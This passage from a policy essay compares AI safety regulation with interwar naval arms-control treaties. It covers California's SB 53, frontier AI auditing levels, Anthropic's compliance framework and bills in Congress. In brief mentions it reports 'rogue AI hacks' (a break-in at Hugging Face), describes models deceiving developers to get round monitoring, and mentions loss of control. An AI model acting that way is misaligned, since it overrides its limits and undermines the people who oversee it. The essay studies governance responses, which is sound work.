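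Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident probably explains the gap. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring counts only outside tests designed to provoke this, and only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Before the bill passed, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that do actual harm. A yearly review could fix the gap only after an incident had exposed it, and SB 53 requires a review of who and what the law covers, not of how it defines an incident.

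### An interpreter who is not a party

An outside body that interprets a treaty achieves little if it wants to avoid conflict. The naval treaties had no such body, but another interwar treaty had something close to one. In 1923 Turkey agreed to keep the straits between the Aegean and the Black Sea free of fortifications. A commission of British, French, Italian and Turkish members supervised the agreement. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency found that disputes between the commission and Turkey over the treaty's meaning went to the League of Nations, which always accepted Turkey's view. The League did not want to get involved in the politics of supervision.

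Under SB 53, California's courts can now rule on whether a developer has followed its safety framework, if the attorney general brings a case. The courts are independent of the companies, but they rule after a model's release, sometimes years after. The law also lets each developer explain how it decides when a modified model needs a new report. Google's dispute over Deep Think was about this question, and under SB 53 Google would still be the first to answer it.

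*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had promised risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not published them. This is one group's accusation, and without a public ruling, outsiders have to judge it from the documents.

Financial regulation has a faster procedure. A company that is unsure whether a plan is legal can ask the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who may reply with a "no-action letter" saying they would not recommend enforcement action against the company. An AI regulator with a similar procedure could have told OpenAI, before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, whether the misalignment safeguards applied. The regulator would need staff who understood the technology and could answer within days. Asking would also have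 to be mandatory, because companies would otherwise ask only when they expected a favorable answer.

### The 1936 exchange of building plans

The 1936 treaty had no inspectors, so it tried to limit breaches and surprises by making governments tell each other more, and earlier. The procedure had four steps:

1. In the first four months of each year, a government told the others how many ships of each class it planned to build or buy, and the calibre of each ship's largest gun.
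2. At least four months before laying a keel, it sent the ship's particulars, including displacement, length, breadth, draught, engine power, speed, guns and torpedo tubes.
3. If it made an important change to the design before laying the keel, it had to report the change and wait another four months.
4. Within a month of completing the ship, it sent the same particulars again.

A government could not start building a ship that it had left out of its annual programmes. The other governments had to keep the information confidential until that government published it, so a navy could warn its rivals without making its plans public.

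A long list of particulars is harder to falsify than a single weight, because the figures have to agree with one another. Naval architects can estimate a ship's displacement from its engines:

displacement = (C × power ÷ speed³)^(3/2)

C is a constant taken from similar ships. If a cruiser is 15 per cent heavier than its government declares, it needs about 10 per cent more power than the declared ship would. A rival might notice the difference, but a cheat could easily hide it by overstating the ship's speed. For a 30-knot ship, one extra knot is enough to account for the extra power. Germany exchanged similar information with Britain under their separate agreement, but still declared the *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons.

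The exchange was more useful for preventing surprise, because honest governments learned of each other's ships before construction began, when they could still adjust their own plans. But the evidence is thin, because the treaty came into force in July 1937 and war broke out just over two years later. The signatories valued the system enough to add a protocol expressing their hope that it would continue after the treaty expired.

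Notice can also work when the parties have no common unit of measurement. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explains that Turkey, Greece and the Soviet Union had such different ships and coastlines that a fair ratio was nearly impossible to calculate, so they settled for notice of new warships. The same approach could suit AI because the pace of AI development is also hard to measure.

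No AI law has an equivalent of the four-month wait. SB 53 lets a company publish its report on the day it releases the model. Under a closer counterpart, companies would submit a confidential list of planned training runs each year, then give details of each run some months before it starts. They could send this information to a regulator, because sending it to each other might break antitrust law.

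A regulator could then check the details against one another, much as a navy could. The number of operations in a training run equals the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed achieved, times the length of the run. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and achieve 40 per cent of that, would reach California's threshold in about 145 days. An inspector who knew everything except the share achieved, and thought it lay between 30 and 50 per cent, could be wrong by a quarter in either direction. That margin of error is wider than for most estimates of an Italian cruiser, but narrow enough to spot a very large undeclared run.

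### Frontier AI auditing

A false declaration is most likely to be discovered if someone independent can check it against the underlying evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that outside experts with secure access to confidential information check whether a company's safety claims are true and compare its practices with relevant standards. It recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of models, security and decision-making, because testing only the released product would miss most of this.

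The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Brundage and colleagues' view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly information from the company, as in the best current assessments | A baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More confidential information and less of the company's word, with a wider look at its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
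| 3 | Few untested assumptions, across the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Only a level 4 audit, which nobody can yet carry out, would be certain to catch a company that knowingly made false reports, as Italy did about its cruisers. Lower-level audits should still catch mistakes, careless testing and many clumsier lies.

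At the higher levels, auditors would interview staff and examine the inside of models, training procedures, the company's allocation of computing power, and records of its decisions. To protect secrets, the company could show the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on its own premises. Because AI systems change quickly, each finding would state the conditions it depends on and lapse when they no longer hold.

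The naval record offers little direct evidence for audits, since the 1968 study found no clear link between supervision and compliance in the interwar treaties. Better evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had some factories audited by randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories polluted less. An AI company's safety is harder to recheck than a factory's emissions, but the experiment suggests that who picks and pays the auditor matters a great deal.

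Brundage and colleagues recommend several such protections. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard contracts, so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. Anyone moving between an auditor and an AI company, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new job. Another body, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would audit the auditors and could take away their accreditation. Congress created that board in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that promote or carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in the idea, but the need for oversight of auditors is hard to dispute.

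So far, American companies have agreed to something much looser. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 called for an external auditor and a review by a board committee, but set no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six signatories have now accepted some deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each is to form an internal safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The deadlines are voluntary, and there is none for finishing the audits. The deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before the one for the standards, which each company will set for itself.

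An audit also needs consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in an interview for *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. Someone has to set standards of measurement, tell the right people about a failed check, and require the company to fix the problem. The Allied inspectors in Germany lacked the power to require fixes.

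### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

An auditor can only check a company against a standard, and companies have good reason to keep the legally binding standard modest. Anthropic publicly supported SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect in January 2026, Anthropic published a new document for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework, instead of filing its Responsible Scaling Policy.

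Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls the new document "significantly thinner". She argues that it defined levels of risk but did not bind Anthropic to particular safeguards at each level. The state could enforce the new document, but it left Anthropic a great deal of discretion. The Responsible Scaling Policy had detailed commitments, at that time including the promise to pause, but they were voluntary and the state could not enforce them.

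When Anthropic published the framework, it said the framework would satisfy SB 53 and other regulations. The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a voluntary statement of what the company thought best practice should be, even where that exceeded or differed from the law.

This argument has some merit. If every ambitious promise carried a possible penalty, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to make fewer of them. Experimental policies also need room to change. But without those penalties, the state can enforce only the promises that the company finds easiest to keep. OpenAI's separate framework for SB 53 has the same weakness.

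Filing a separate document probably mattered less to the fate of Anthropic's pause promise than critics suggest. If Anthropic had filed the Responsible Scaling Policy itself, SB 53 would still have let it delete the promise in February, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days, which it did anyway. Filing the policy would have let the state punish a breach of the promise only in the eight weeks or so before the change. The law still partly covers the voluntary policy, because the ban on false statements applies to anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk.

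### Who should write the standards

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, has defended the law's flexibility. By Gallagher's summary, he argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to work out the best standards, so people who understand the technology should lead. Ball advised on *Trust but Verify* while at a think tank and now works at OpenAI, which benefits from flexible rules. His argument is still strong. If a legislature had fixed detailed tests in 2023, it would have written them for models that few people now use, and companies might have spent their effort on passing obsolete tests.

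Gallagher accepts that policymakers should not write technical standards, but she objects to leaving the job to the companies that must meet them. She argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it complied, because Anthropic designed the framework to be easy to pass. Anthropic would dispute the motive, but she is right that the public learns very little from a clean audit against a weak standard.

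Navies had a similar arrangement in 1922, when Hughes took the treaty's cruiser limits from the US Navy's own General Board. Lord Cecil, who resigned after the Geneva conference, thought experts should be "on tap but never on top".

Accounting has a workable compromise in which a private board of specialists writes the rules for American company accounts and the SEC oversees the board. Gallagher also cites a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which the government would set the results it wants and license private regulators, which would compete to find ways of achieving them. The government would have to be willing to withdraw licences, since a regulator could otherwise attract clients by being lenient.

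According to Rubio-Licht, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating their own body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed such a body in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, but most American brokerage firms have to join it, and it can fine or expel them under the SEC's supervision. An AI body without compulsory membership would have much less power, because a company that disliked a ruling could leave.

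Elon Musk suggested instead that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models. Rivals would be highly motivated to find faults, but they would also learn a lot about the models they tested. Rival governments have often refused to admit each other's inspectors for the same reason.

### Three proposals in Congress

A federal law could settle who writes the standards and who applies them. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in early December 2026, compared the three main proposals, none of which had become law. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

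- **The FRONTIER Act.** Rubio-Licht reports that the version OpenAI backed in September would have required developers to bring outside evaluators into their development work. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act.** A developer would need government approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

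The MONITOR Act would do most to stop companies from judging their own releases. But approval before release would by itself do little about a model that a company keeps for its own research, and it could push companies towards using their best models that way. The SAFE AI Act comes closer to covering internal work, because its evaluators would be present during development. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, which is a long time if Amodei is right about the dangers of the next 6 to 12 months.

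### Notice periods and duties that last

The 1936 treaty was harder to leave than the Washington treaty. It ran to the end of 1942, and no clause let a member withdraw early by giving notice. Under its escalator clause, a member normally had to wait three months after giving notice before exceeding the limits. But a member at war could suspend its obligations almost at once, and in 1939 this mattered more than the slower procedures.

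Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its framework without warning and has 30 days to publish its reasons. It must always have a framework that covers the ten subjects, so it cannot withdraw altogether, but it can promise less about each.

A better rule would let a company strengthen its framework immediately but make it wait, perhaps 90 days, before a weaker version took effect, so that people could object first. The waiting period would need an exception for safety rules that turned out to do harm. Someone independent would also have to decide which changes weaken a framework, since a company can usually describe a change as a clarification.

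General laws are harder to escape, because a company cannot rewrite them. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the company a "public nuisance" under state law and its safety promises deceptive. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he considers risky.

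Those profits could far exceed $1 million. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since July. The state has not yet proved its case. If it wins, companies will have to take their public promises more seriously, though some may respond by promising less.

Governments can also undo rules. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. As Gallagher points out, the White House proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks to replace them. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a company that wanted to escape its rules could lobby the federal government to override them.

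| Evasion pattern | Naval remedy | AI counterpart | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Caps on smaller warships (1930); ban on ships between classes (1936) | SB 53's coverage of internal use and yearly review of definitions | In force; first review due by 1 January 2027 |
| Self-serving interpretation | None, since changing the text required every power's consent | Courts, a federal regulator or a standards body | Courts can rule after the event; the others are proposals |
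| Breach | Exchange of building plans and ship particulars (1936), without inspectors | Published risk assessments, incident reports, protection for employees who report violations, outside audits | The first three are law in California; the six companies' audits are voluntary and have no completion date |
| Withdrawal | Two years' notice (1922); a fixed term to 1942 (1936) | Published reasons for weakening a framework; state and European law | In force, but SB 53 requires no advance notice and Congress could override it |
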